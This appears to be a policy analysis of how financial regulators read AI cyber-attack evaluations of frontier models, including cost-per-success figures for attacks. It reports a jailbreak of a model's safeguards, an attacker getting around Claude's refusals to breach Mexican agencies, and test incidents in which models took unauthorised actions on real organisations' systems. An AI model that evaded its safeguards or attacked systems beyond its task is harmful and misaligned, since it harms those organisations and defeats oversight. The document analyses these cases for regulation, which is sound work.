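An evaluation makes an attack look easier than it would be in practice if it leaves out defenders, gives the model network access, or removes the model's safeguards. However, a criminal can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

When a model attempts a test only a few times, chance can push its score up or down. But reports tend to single out the first model to complete a test, and a model is more likely to be first if it was lucky.

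Nobody has measured all these effects together, so their net direction is unknown. If a larger budget would raise Mythos Preview's success rate on the range from 30% to 60%, and a security team would stop half of the otherwise successful attacks, the two effects would cancel out and the true rate would match the published 30%. The true rate would be 10% if the team stopped five in six of those attacks, and 50% if it stopped one in six.

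### What each document kept

The table traces AISI's conditions through two BIS papers, the ESRB's analytical note, its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), and the UK and ECB documents for firms.

| Document | Token budget | Defenders | Network access | Attempts | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, post of 13 April | "100M token budget" | Ranges lack "active defenders and defensive tooling" | "given network access" | 3 successes in 10 | Attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" |
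| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS Bulletin 129, July | In chart notes. In the text, an attack "consumes approximately 100 million tokens" | No mention | No mention | 10, in a chart note. In the text, success "in some attempts" | Achieve "a full network takeover" |
| Crisanto and colleagues, BIS paper, September | No mention in the main text | Tests "do not include active defenders" | "once they have network access" | 6 and 3 successes in 10 on the two ranges | Repeats AISI's "small, weakly defended" wording |
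| ESRB, analytical note, July | On the axis of AISI's chart | No mention | No mention | No success rate | Attack "complex systems", according to reports |
| ESRB, warning of 25 June | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | Attack "complex systems" |
| FCA and others, joint statement of 15 May | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | Exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" |
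| Buch, ECB letter of 7 July | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | Generate "functioning exploits at unprecedented speed" |

The UK authorities published their statement a month after AISI's April post and before either BIS paper. Crisanto and colleagues wrote last but kept more of the conditions than any of the other financial bodies, so the documents do not form a single chain in which each one dropped more conditions.

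In their main text, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took over the whole network "in some attempts", which could mean one in ten or nine in ten. They also wrote that Mythos was the first model to reach an "inflection point" at which a model can "reliably link steps" in an attack. AISI's results at the time were three successes in ten for the first checkpoint and six in ten for the later one, rates that few people would call reliable.

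They did not mention that the ranges lack defenders, although they noted that defenders can use the same kind of model to anticipate and detect intrusions. The omission may be because their paper is largely about the economics of attack and defence, and a token budget is easier to convert into a price than the absence of a security team. They did say that testers deliberately plant the weakness in capture-the-flag tasks, which also makes the tests easier than a real attack.

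By contrast, the main text of the later paper, by Crisanto and colleagues, covers the evaluation's lack of defenders, detection systems and penalties, but not the 100-million-token cap. Supervisors could overestimate the risk to a well-defended bank if they read only the Bulletin, or miss that more computing power might raise the scores if they read only the later paper.

Crisanto and colleagues also combined results from what were probably two versions of Mythos Preview. Their expert-task score of 68.6% comes from a comparison AISI published on 30 April, while their range results come from the later checkpoint, which AISI first reported on 13 May. Together, the figures suggest that Mythos Preview was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at individual skills but much better at long attacks, though part of that contrast may come from the change of version.

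The same confusion affected a wider debate about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos, which scored close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners in April. Some people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were looking at the early version's results.

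Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The 90% intervals (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap, so the size of the stronger version's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. In this case, losing the version label would lead a regulator to underestimate the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

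In their BIS paper, Crisanto and colleagues attributed three completions of the "The Last Ones" range to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only selected organisations could use, but AISI's text names GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. A supervisor could therefore conclude from the BIS paper that only restricted models had completed the range.

### How "weakly defended" became "complex"

In May, AISI described its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks", which was even more cautious than its wording in April. The ESRB warned on 25 June that frontier models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems".

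The executive summary of the ESRB's analytical note also uses the phrase "complex systems", but with more hedging. The note says that models "are reported to be" capable of such attacks, and two footnotes add that the entire attack chain is not necessarily fully autonomous and that data on real-world use are limited. The warning repeats the claim but omits the word "reported" and both footnotes. It also refers to models "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks", which is close to the reading that the footnote on autonomy was meant to prevent.

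Other claims are also stronger in the warning. The note describes models' capabilities as "rivalling those of humans", while the warning says they rival "leading human experts". The note says models can "reportedly" cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread exploitation to less than a day. The warning states as fact that they can produce exploits in "minutes or hours".

The board may have removed the hedges, or some of them may have been added to the note after the board adopted the warning. The warning cites the note as a June publication, but the note's cover is dated July. In either case, the more cautious version is in the note, which has less formal weight than the warning.

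The bigger change, from weakly defended networks to complex systems, already appears in the note. The ESRB reprinted AISI's chart from the May post and called the results "official benchmarks", but left out AISI's description of the networks as undefended.

The ESRB did not directly contradict AISI, because a system can be both complex and weakly defended. It also relied on reports that models had found flaws in major operating systems, which are complex. But a bank's board would probably take "complex systems" to include the bank's own monitored network, and AISI's tests did not support that reading.

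The stronger wording has since gained some support. Crisanto and colleagues called the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July preliminary evidence that abilities measured in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. They also noted that Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. The incident shows that a model can break into a real company and that defenders can affect what happens after a break-in.

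The ESRB's note also exaggerates the jump between generations of models by comparing the latest models' best attempts with older models' averages. The ESRB reported that the latest models "are able to complete all steps" of the range. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% on average. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, which is about double the older average, but a reader could easily take the gap to be 100% against 34%. The older figure may also be less precise, because AISI gave some of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five attempts at the full token budget.

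### The UK statement and the ECB letter

The UK authorities wrote that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceed those of a skilled practitioner, but they did not name a task, a score or a tester. In the FCA's version, the words "cyber capabilities" link to an external page, which is the only source for the comparison. Anyone who prints the statement or copies its text loses that link.

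*The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (Bank of England, 2026) refers firms to NCSC guidance. The guidance titles cover a coming wave of patches, how defenders should prepare, and ten questions to ask when using AI to find flaws. This is useful to a security team, but a board member would need another source to learn how testers compared models with people.

AISI calls the third of its four levels of capture-the-flag tasks "practitioner", so the comparison may come from there. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of tasks even at the expert level above it. But AISI cautioned in May that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly, yet easily completes others people find hard. The UK authorities' claim is therefore true of some hacking tasks, but they did not specify which in their statement.

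Buch also gave no test conditions, but her claim needed fewer. She wrote that models can find software flaws and produce working exploits very quickly. Doing that is much less than taking over a network, and it does not depend on the target's defenders.

AISI's ranges also start from the same assumption as her annex, that the attacker is already inside. The access AISI gave the model therefore doesn't bias the results for a bank that plans on that assumption. The bank would still have to allow for its own monitoring, because the ranges have none.

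### What one successful attack would cost

One attempt with Mythos Preview at AISI's token cap costs $5,000 to $10,000. Aldasoro and colleagues gave this as the cost of a full attack, but most of AISI's first ten attempts failed, and an attacker has to pay for the failures too.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains a better measure that Irregular proposed, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At the Bulletin's prices, ten attempts would cost $50,000 to $100,000. The first Mythos checkpoint succeeded three times, so each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000.

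This sum assumes that every attempt uses the full budget, that the attacker already has access to a network as vulnerable as AISI's, and that the attacker can fail several times without anyone noticing. On a monitored network, the attacker might get only one try and would pay $5,000 to $10,000 for at most a 30% chance of success.

With three successes in only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%, which means a cost per success of roughly $8,000 to $150,000.

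The result also changes with the model:

| Model | Cost per attempt, from the Bulletin | Successes in ten, from AISI | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | $5,000 to $10,000 | 3 | $17,000 to $33,000 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | $5,000 to $10,000 | 6 | $8,000 to $17,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,000 to $2,000 | 3 | $3,300 to $6,700 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded half as often as the later Mythos checkpoint but would cost less than half as much per success. An attacker who can try repeatedly may therefore get better value from the lower-scoring model.

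Aldasoro and colleagues also wrote that cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek can cost as little as $50 to $100 "per attack", and Crisanto and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek figure. Neither paper gives a success rate for these models on the range. If such a model never succeeds, its low price doesn't matter. But one success in about 330 attempts would match the first Mythos checkpoint's cost per success, and at that rate a test of ten attempts would show no successes about 97% of the time.

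A larger token budget can make an attack more likely to succeed but also make each success more expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If doubling the budget to 200 million tokens raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 30% to 45%, each attempt would cost twice as much, and one success would cost about $22,000 to $44,000.

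Cutting the token budget does not always save money, because a model with too few tokens never finishes the task. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. A criminal gang might choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, while a government that badly wants to get into one particular bank might spend far more.

The Bulletin's price may be much too high, given that AISI puts the cost of an attempt of the same length with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much, in line with the Bulletin's comparison with Opus 4.8, an attempt would cost about $425 and one success about $1,400. AISI's earlier runs also suggest that the Bulletin's price is too high. Those runs, which used older models on other tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

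Counting the failures roughly triples the Bulletin's published estimate of $5,000 to $10,000, and using AISI's prices cuts it by more than 90%. So a supervisor should not use that estimate to decide which criminals can afford an attack.

Some readers outside government drew a broader economic lesson from AISI's results. The day after AISI published its April post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quoted the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. Like the Bulletin, this argument includes the token budget but omits the absence of defenders from AISI's tests. A bank can also stop an attack by detecting it or by segmenting its network, without outspending the attacker on tokens.

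Spending also complicates the evidence from real software. Aldasoro and colleagues reported that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Newly published critical flaws across all software rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They cautioned that such counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

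Epoch AI points to another explanation. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so companies may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that weren't real. A regulator who treats the rising counts as a measure of the model's ability is ignoring how much was spent on the search, just as quoting a test score without its token cap ignores how much computation the model was allowed.

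### Scaffolds and rules that name a model

A score measures the model and scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

Some of the reported scaffold effects are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks, when only the scaffold changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun with the same set-up.

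The choice of scaffold seems to affect scores less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on software tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range covers two models, so part of it may come from differences between them. A better model may be able to work around a poor scaffold, and high scores also leave less room for differences.

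*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, is the best recent evidence that scaffolds matter less than models. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. These percentages are small because most of the variation comes from the tasks and from chance. If about half of all attempts succeed, a model's success rate typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points, and a scaffold's by about 3.

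The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, though for another model, GLM-5.3, the scaffold made almost no difference. If a tester caps tokens, a wasteful scaffold can therefore act like a smaller budget, and the two biases add up.

Model rankings can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the estimates are imprecise. A regulator cannot assume that the best model in one scaffold will be the best in all of them.

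None of these studies tested hacking, so the size of the effect on cyber evaluations is uncertain. In their joint work on larger budgets, AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to the result from the model's.

Test conditions often go out of date in research as well as in regulation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested models that were 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time on Epoch AI's capability index. A regulator who relies on published research may therefore underestimate what the best current systems can do, even if the research is accurate.

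Rules and warnings that apply to particular models can miss improvements that come from the scaffold. Germany's BaFin has warned banks about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and a US executive order gives special treatment to "covered frontier models". Someone could get stronger results by putting an older model in a better scaffold, with no new release for a regulator to notice.

New York's guidance is less exposed to this problem. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the release of a frontier model is only one example of the technological developments the guidance covers, so a much better scaffold could also count.

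Identifying a system only by its model can also make it look more dangerous than it is, since a model without tools cannot attack anyone. Crisanto and colleagues advised firms to assess the whole AI system, but their table of working exploits lists five models and no scaffolds, so readers cannot tell which system produced each result.

The right test depends on whose system the supervisor is worried about. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying several scaffolds to judge the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system to judge a deployed product. A bank can test its own agent with the scaffold it uses, but it does not know what attackers will build, so a low score in one simple scaffold is a weak reason to leave a model out of a warning.

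## Where have misreadings led to too much or too little regulation?

A regulator can misread an evaluation and still ask firms for the right thing. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on undefended networks, and the ESRB later warned of attacks on "complex systems". But a bank that improved its monitoring because of that warning probably needed better monitoring anyway. A misreading matters only if the authority would have demanded something different had it read the evaluation correctly, such as a longer deadline or no restriction at all.

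This test is hard to apply because few authorities said which evidence had persuaded them. It is easier to show that a mistake did no harm. If an authority made its demand before the mistake, or had other good evidence to support the demand, the demand would have been the same without the mistake.

### The time-horizon error

In September, Crisanto and colleagues reported AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled about every 4.7 months. AISI had not found that the time needed for difficult tasks was dropping, but Crisanto and colleagues took the estimate as a sign of speed and warned that defenders would have less time to patch if that time "keeps dropping".

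The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take humans, not how long they take the model. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction for METR's own estimates.

A model with a longer horizon may even carry out longer attacks, because it can keep working on a hard task. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

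Crisanto and colleagues were still right that AI can make attacks faster. METR found that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. But that speed advantage could stay the same while the time horizon doubles, so the 4.7-month doubling time doesn't measure how quickly defenders are losing time.

None of the paper's main recommendations depends on the error. Crisanto and colleagues wanted quicker decisions by boards, faster patching, and better response and recovery. Their other evidence for urgency included figures from the telecoms company Verizon that would justify faster patching even without AISI's time horizon. Attackers first got in through unpatched flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA considered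 critical, down from 38% a year earlier.

The paper also came out after the UK statement, the ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning, so it could not have influenced them.

The error would do harm if a supervisor based patching deadlines on it. A supervisor who thought attack times were halving every 4.7 months might cut a 30-day deadline to about five days after one year and less than a day after two. No authority is known to have done this.

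A correct reading would emphasize the number of attacks. As horizons grow, models can carry out more of an attack without an expert, so more people can attempt one and a single person can run several at once. If a bank patches within two days but its response team can handle only one intrusion at a time, a second team could help more than a shorter patching deadline.

Time horizons are also too imprecise to serve as a legal threshold. In January, METR (2026) published a list of common misreadings written by one of the method's main authors. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so a rule for models with a horizon above four hours might or might not have covered it.

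### The costs of faster patching

Banks test patches before installing them because a faulty one can stop a service. This risk underlies the ESRB's concern about a surge of critical patches. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. The update was not a patch for a flaw, but it shows how much damage a defect can do when software reaches many machines at once.

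Whether faster patching is worth that risk depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a bank installs 100 urgent patches a year. If it tests each patch for five days, one in 200 causes an outage; if it tests for one day, one in 50 does. The shorter tests cause 1.5 extra outages a year but save 400 days of exposure in total. If a breach costs 20 times as much as an outage, the shorter tests are worth it only when the daily chance of a breach through a given unpatched flaw is above about 1 in 5,300.

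No published evaluation gives the probability of a breach. AISI's ranges start with the attacker inside an undefended network, which raises the success rate, but the token cap lowers it. Because of the cap, a supervisor who took AISI's success rate as the chance of a breach could lead a bank to test too little.

There is little evidence that misreadings have led to too much or too little regulation. The UK statement, the ECB's letter and the ESRB's warning do not set banks a deadline for installing patches. The industry guidance to install fixes within days or even hours is voluntary, and CISA's three-day deadline binds only federal agencies. No documented outage at a financial firm has resulted from any of these documents.

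Supervisors could create a conflict by pressing banks to patch faster while treating every interruption as a failure. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, argued that firms need to patch outside normal maintenance windows. It wanted more tolerance for planned downtime, which it saw as a sign of responsible security. Its members would benefit, but the argument is sound because a bank that has to avoid even a planned two-hour stop may delay a patch or skip some of the tests.

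The ESRB also warned that some costs are fixed regardless of a firm's size. Keeping one security analyst on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, which is 10% of the workforce at a firm with 50 employees and 0.01% at a bank with 50,000. A small firm can pay an outside company for monitoring, but if many firms choose the same company, a failure there affects all of them.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, a description that fits some small firms better than a large bank. A correct reading of its results would therefore not necessarily mean asking less of small firms. Yet the ECB set its deadline for the largest banks, and the EU's three financial authorities only "encouraged" smaller firms to adjust. Regulators probably asked more of large banks because of their mandates and the greater damage a large bank's failure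 would cause, so the difference is not evidence that anyone misread the test.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest candidate for excessive regulation is the US export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which restricted a defensive tool. It barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. US banks therefore lost access too.

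The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

The government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and Crisanto and colleagues add that the company had introduced a safeguard against the specific problem. Access began to return on 1 July.

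The suspension harmed defenders, but probably not much. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few banks could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Organisations using Mythos 5 to check critical software had the most to lose, because Fable 5's filters already blocked much of that work. No one has published an estimate of how many flaws stayed unfixed because of the suspension.

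The episode may have a lasting effect on how firms use these models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If the government imposed similar controls again, a bank with an international security team might have to work out who could keep using a model.

There was a reasonable case for acting. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's cyber abilities. A jailbreak demonstrated on minor flaws might also have worked on serious ones. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Unlike a successful attack on a bank, a suspension can be reversed after a few weeks.

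Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in winning this argument, replied that no model has perfect safeguards, so applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

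The nationality rule also fitted the concern poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

If Anthropic's account is complete, the government did not consider whether attackers could find the same flaws with GPT-5.5. If they could, suspending Fable 5 would do little to stop them, and a narrower response, such as asking for a new safeguard while the model stayed available, would have been enough. But the government may have had evidence that it did not share with Anthropic, so it is plausible but not proven that the suspension was excessive.

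The government handled OpenAI's next model differently. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had not yet released the model to the public, so the limit did not interrupt anyone's work.

### Undefended networks as reassurance

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and some people found this reassuring. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *That Mythos Moment* that AISI had "debunked extreme fears", partly because its tests had no security team or monitoring. The firm was right that nobody could assume the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation, but AISI had not tested this, so nobody could assume it would fail either.

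No regulator is known to have softened a demand for this reason. US federal regulators set no formal expectations, but they cited the pace of change as their reason. Stephenson Harwood itself used AISI's results to urge companies to improve their basic security.

Regulators would still be wrong to wait for proof that a model can beat defenders on its own, because a human attacker can help it. Crisanto and colleagues describe a case in which one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attacker took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals.

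The attacker directed the operation and broke into several of the agencies by hand. AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone, so they would not have shown how much the attacker could achieve with AI tools. The attack ended about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and neither AI tool needed Mythos-level abilities to be useful.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

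Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI disclosed the first, a break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 July. The OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026).

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a mistake in the test set-up had left them connected to the internet.

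AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cyber tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These incidents are better evidence about real networks than "The Last Ones", because nobody had built the targets for a test. Anthropic said Claude had used only basic techniques in the three cases it described in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, while Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems. A bank with monitoring therefore cannot assume that it would notice an AI-enabled intruder.

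Anthropic initially found that six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed had reached real organisations. This does not mean that Claude has a 0.004% chance of breaking into a company, because the testers never intended any of those runs to attack one. The incidents also do not show what would happen at a large bank with strong defences.

The test conditions made attacks easier than they would be for an ordinary customer:

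| Condition | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Reduced to measure full ability | No cyber filters, but ordinary safety training | Filters and monitoring on closed models, removable on open-weight ones |
| Computing power and time | "Substantial computing power", according to Crisanto and colleagues | About 10 to 34 hours of active work per run | Whatever the user can pay for |
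| Instructions | Solve a hacking benchmark | Break into a simulated target | Any request, but closed models may refuse |

Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyber attack. This is relevant to a bank worried about its own customer-service agent, but less reassuring about criminals, who would give that instruction and could use an open-weight model without filters. The developers wrote most of these accounts themselves, though METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

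A supervisor could also confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. In a simulated replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 30%. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 behaves better when a test goes wrong. But Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws in Anthropic's other tests, so the lower rate does not mean that it is a weaker hacking tool.

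Most of the year's demands, including those in the UK and ECB documents, were issued before the disclosures. The later documents give no sign of a change in course. In October, New Zealand's authorities still concentrated on basic controls. It is therefore unclear whether regulators would have asked for more if they had known about the incidents in spring.

### Measures that name one model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A measure that covered only Mythos would have missed GPT-5.5, which nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview.

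The June directive applied only to two Anthropic models. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the directive was both too broad and too narrow, because it cut off defenders while leaving attackers an alternative. The government's separate request to OpenAI covered GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5.

Financial supervisors mostly avoided the problem. Australia's APRA and Germany's BaFin named models only as examples, and the duties behind their warnings apply whatever tool an attacker uses. A bank might still respond too narrowly by checking only whether it could withstand attacks that use Mythos and ignoring the open-weight models that may match it months later, though there is no documented case of this.

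### Sceptics and later evidence

Some experts thought the reaction to Mythos was overstated. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, called it "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood. Other critics compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's 2019 statement that its GPT-2 language model was too dangerous to release in full.

Epoch AI found some support for the sceptics in June. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The lead maintainer of the curl code library saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was much better at finding problems than earlier tools. GPT-5.5 had also been generally available for weeks without causing a catastrophe.

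Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, though heavy spending on searching for flaws may explain much of the rise. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain.

Later evidence has weakened the claim that the abilities themselves were hype. The test incidents showed that models could enter real systems, and in September GPT-6 Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. According to Anand and colleagues, CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. That attack does not show that a model could have broken into the banks without human help.

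If LeCun is right that cheap models can do what Mythos does, restricting Mythos achieves less. But a regulator might miss that banks would then have even more reason to patch quickly, because attackers would already have the tools. A sceptic about Anthropic's claims could therefore oppose the June suspension and still support the ECB's letter.

### Basic security, and demands that depend on the size of the threat

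The regulators' best defence is that most of their demands made sense whether the scores were too high or too low. Banks should control who can log in, replace outdated systems and fix the weaknesses their inspectors have already found. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that these basic measures stay the same with frontier AI, but that firms have to apply them faster and more intensively.

The attacks described above support this argument. According to Crisanto and colleagues, standard controls such as patching, changing passwords and segmenting networks could have addressed many of the weaknesses at the Mexican agencies. In the test incidents that Anthropic described in July, Claude also relied on basic weaknesses.

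But the argument shows only that the demands pointed in the right direction. Regulators also have to decide how quickly firms must act and how much they should spend, which depends on the size of the threat. The table gives examples of how a bank's answer might change.

| Demand | If the threat is smaller than feared | If the threat is as large as feared |
|---|---|---|
| Fix known inspection findings | Do it | Do it sooner |
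| Strengthen logins and access controls | Do it | Do it |
| Patch serious flaws | Within weeks, after full testing | Within days, with extra protection during testing |
| Spend more on recovery | Improve the existing backups | Build a separate copy of the most important systems |
| Rehearse recovery | Restore one failed system | Restore several systems at once |

Basic controls can also be expensive if a regulator wants all of them immediately. The ECB asked only for a plan by October, so a bank that thought the threat was exaggerated could propose and defend a slower timetable. This made a misreading less harmful than if the ECB had set one date for every bank to finish.

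Spending is harder to justify without an estimate of the threat. Suppose a separate copy of a bank's core systems costs €20 million a year and would prevent a loss of €1 billion in a destructive attack. The copy pays for itself only if the chance of such an attack is at least 2% a year. At 0.5%, the bank would do better to spend most of the money elsewhere, perhaps on preventing fraud.

People familiar with regulators' thinking told Anand and colleagues in October that frontier AI might require costly investments in recovery. The Bank of England and the ECB feared that AI could cause serious harm sooner than previously expected, so they were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. Anand and colleagues do not report which evidence led to these fears, so we cannot tell whether a misread evaluation contributed.

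An attacker's ability affects recovery targets less than it affects spending. If a UK bank has set a 12-hour impact tolerance for card payments, an AI model that is better at hacking does not change that limit. It may change how much the bank has to restore in that time, for example if the attacker damages both the payment system and its backup at once.

AISI's ranges provide little help with that question. The test in "The Last Ones" ends when the model has taken over the network, so it does not measure how much an attacker would then destroy or how long a bank would need to rebuild the network.

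## How can a regulator write an expectation that keeps the caveats?

A regulator can keep the most important caveats in a sentence or two. A footnote in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports AISI's finding that models can complete increasingly long tasks "in controlled cybersecurity tests". It correctly describes the length of the tasks rather than the speed of attacks, and makes clear that the evidence came from tests. It omits the token cap and the absence of defenders, but links to AISI's post, which includes both.

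The footnote only describes a threat. A regulator that wants firms to act on it must also choose how to word the demand, and some wordings depend much more on test conditions than others.

### Four ways to word a demand

One option is to name a model, for example by telling banks to prepare for attackers who have Claude Mythos Preview. A security team then knows which evaluations to read. But the demand then depends on almost every condition of those tests, including the checkpoint, the scaffold and whether safeguards were on. It also goes out of date fastest, because testers revise their figures and competitors release similar models. A model's name is therefore more useful as an example with a date attached than as part of the demand.

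A regulator could instead name a capability level, such as "models that complete a 32-step attack on an undefended network in at least half of their attempts". This covers every developer, but someone has to test each new model. The definition also needs a token budget, because a model's success rate can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use.

The number of attempts matters too. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least half the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding less than half the time. With a hundred attempts, those chances fall to about 3% and 2%. A hundred attempts would cost about $8,500 at AISI's price of about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, which a government institute can afford.

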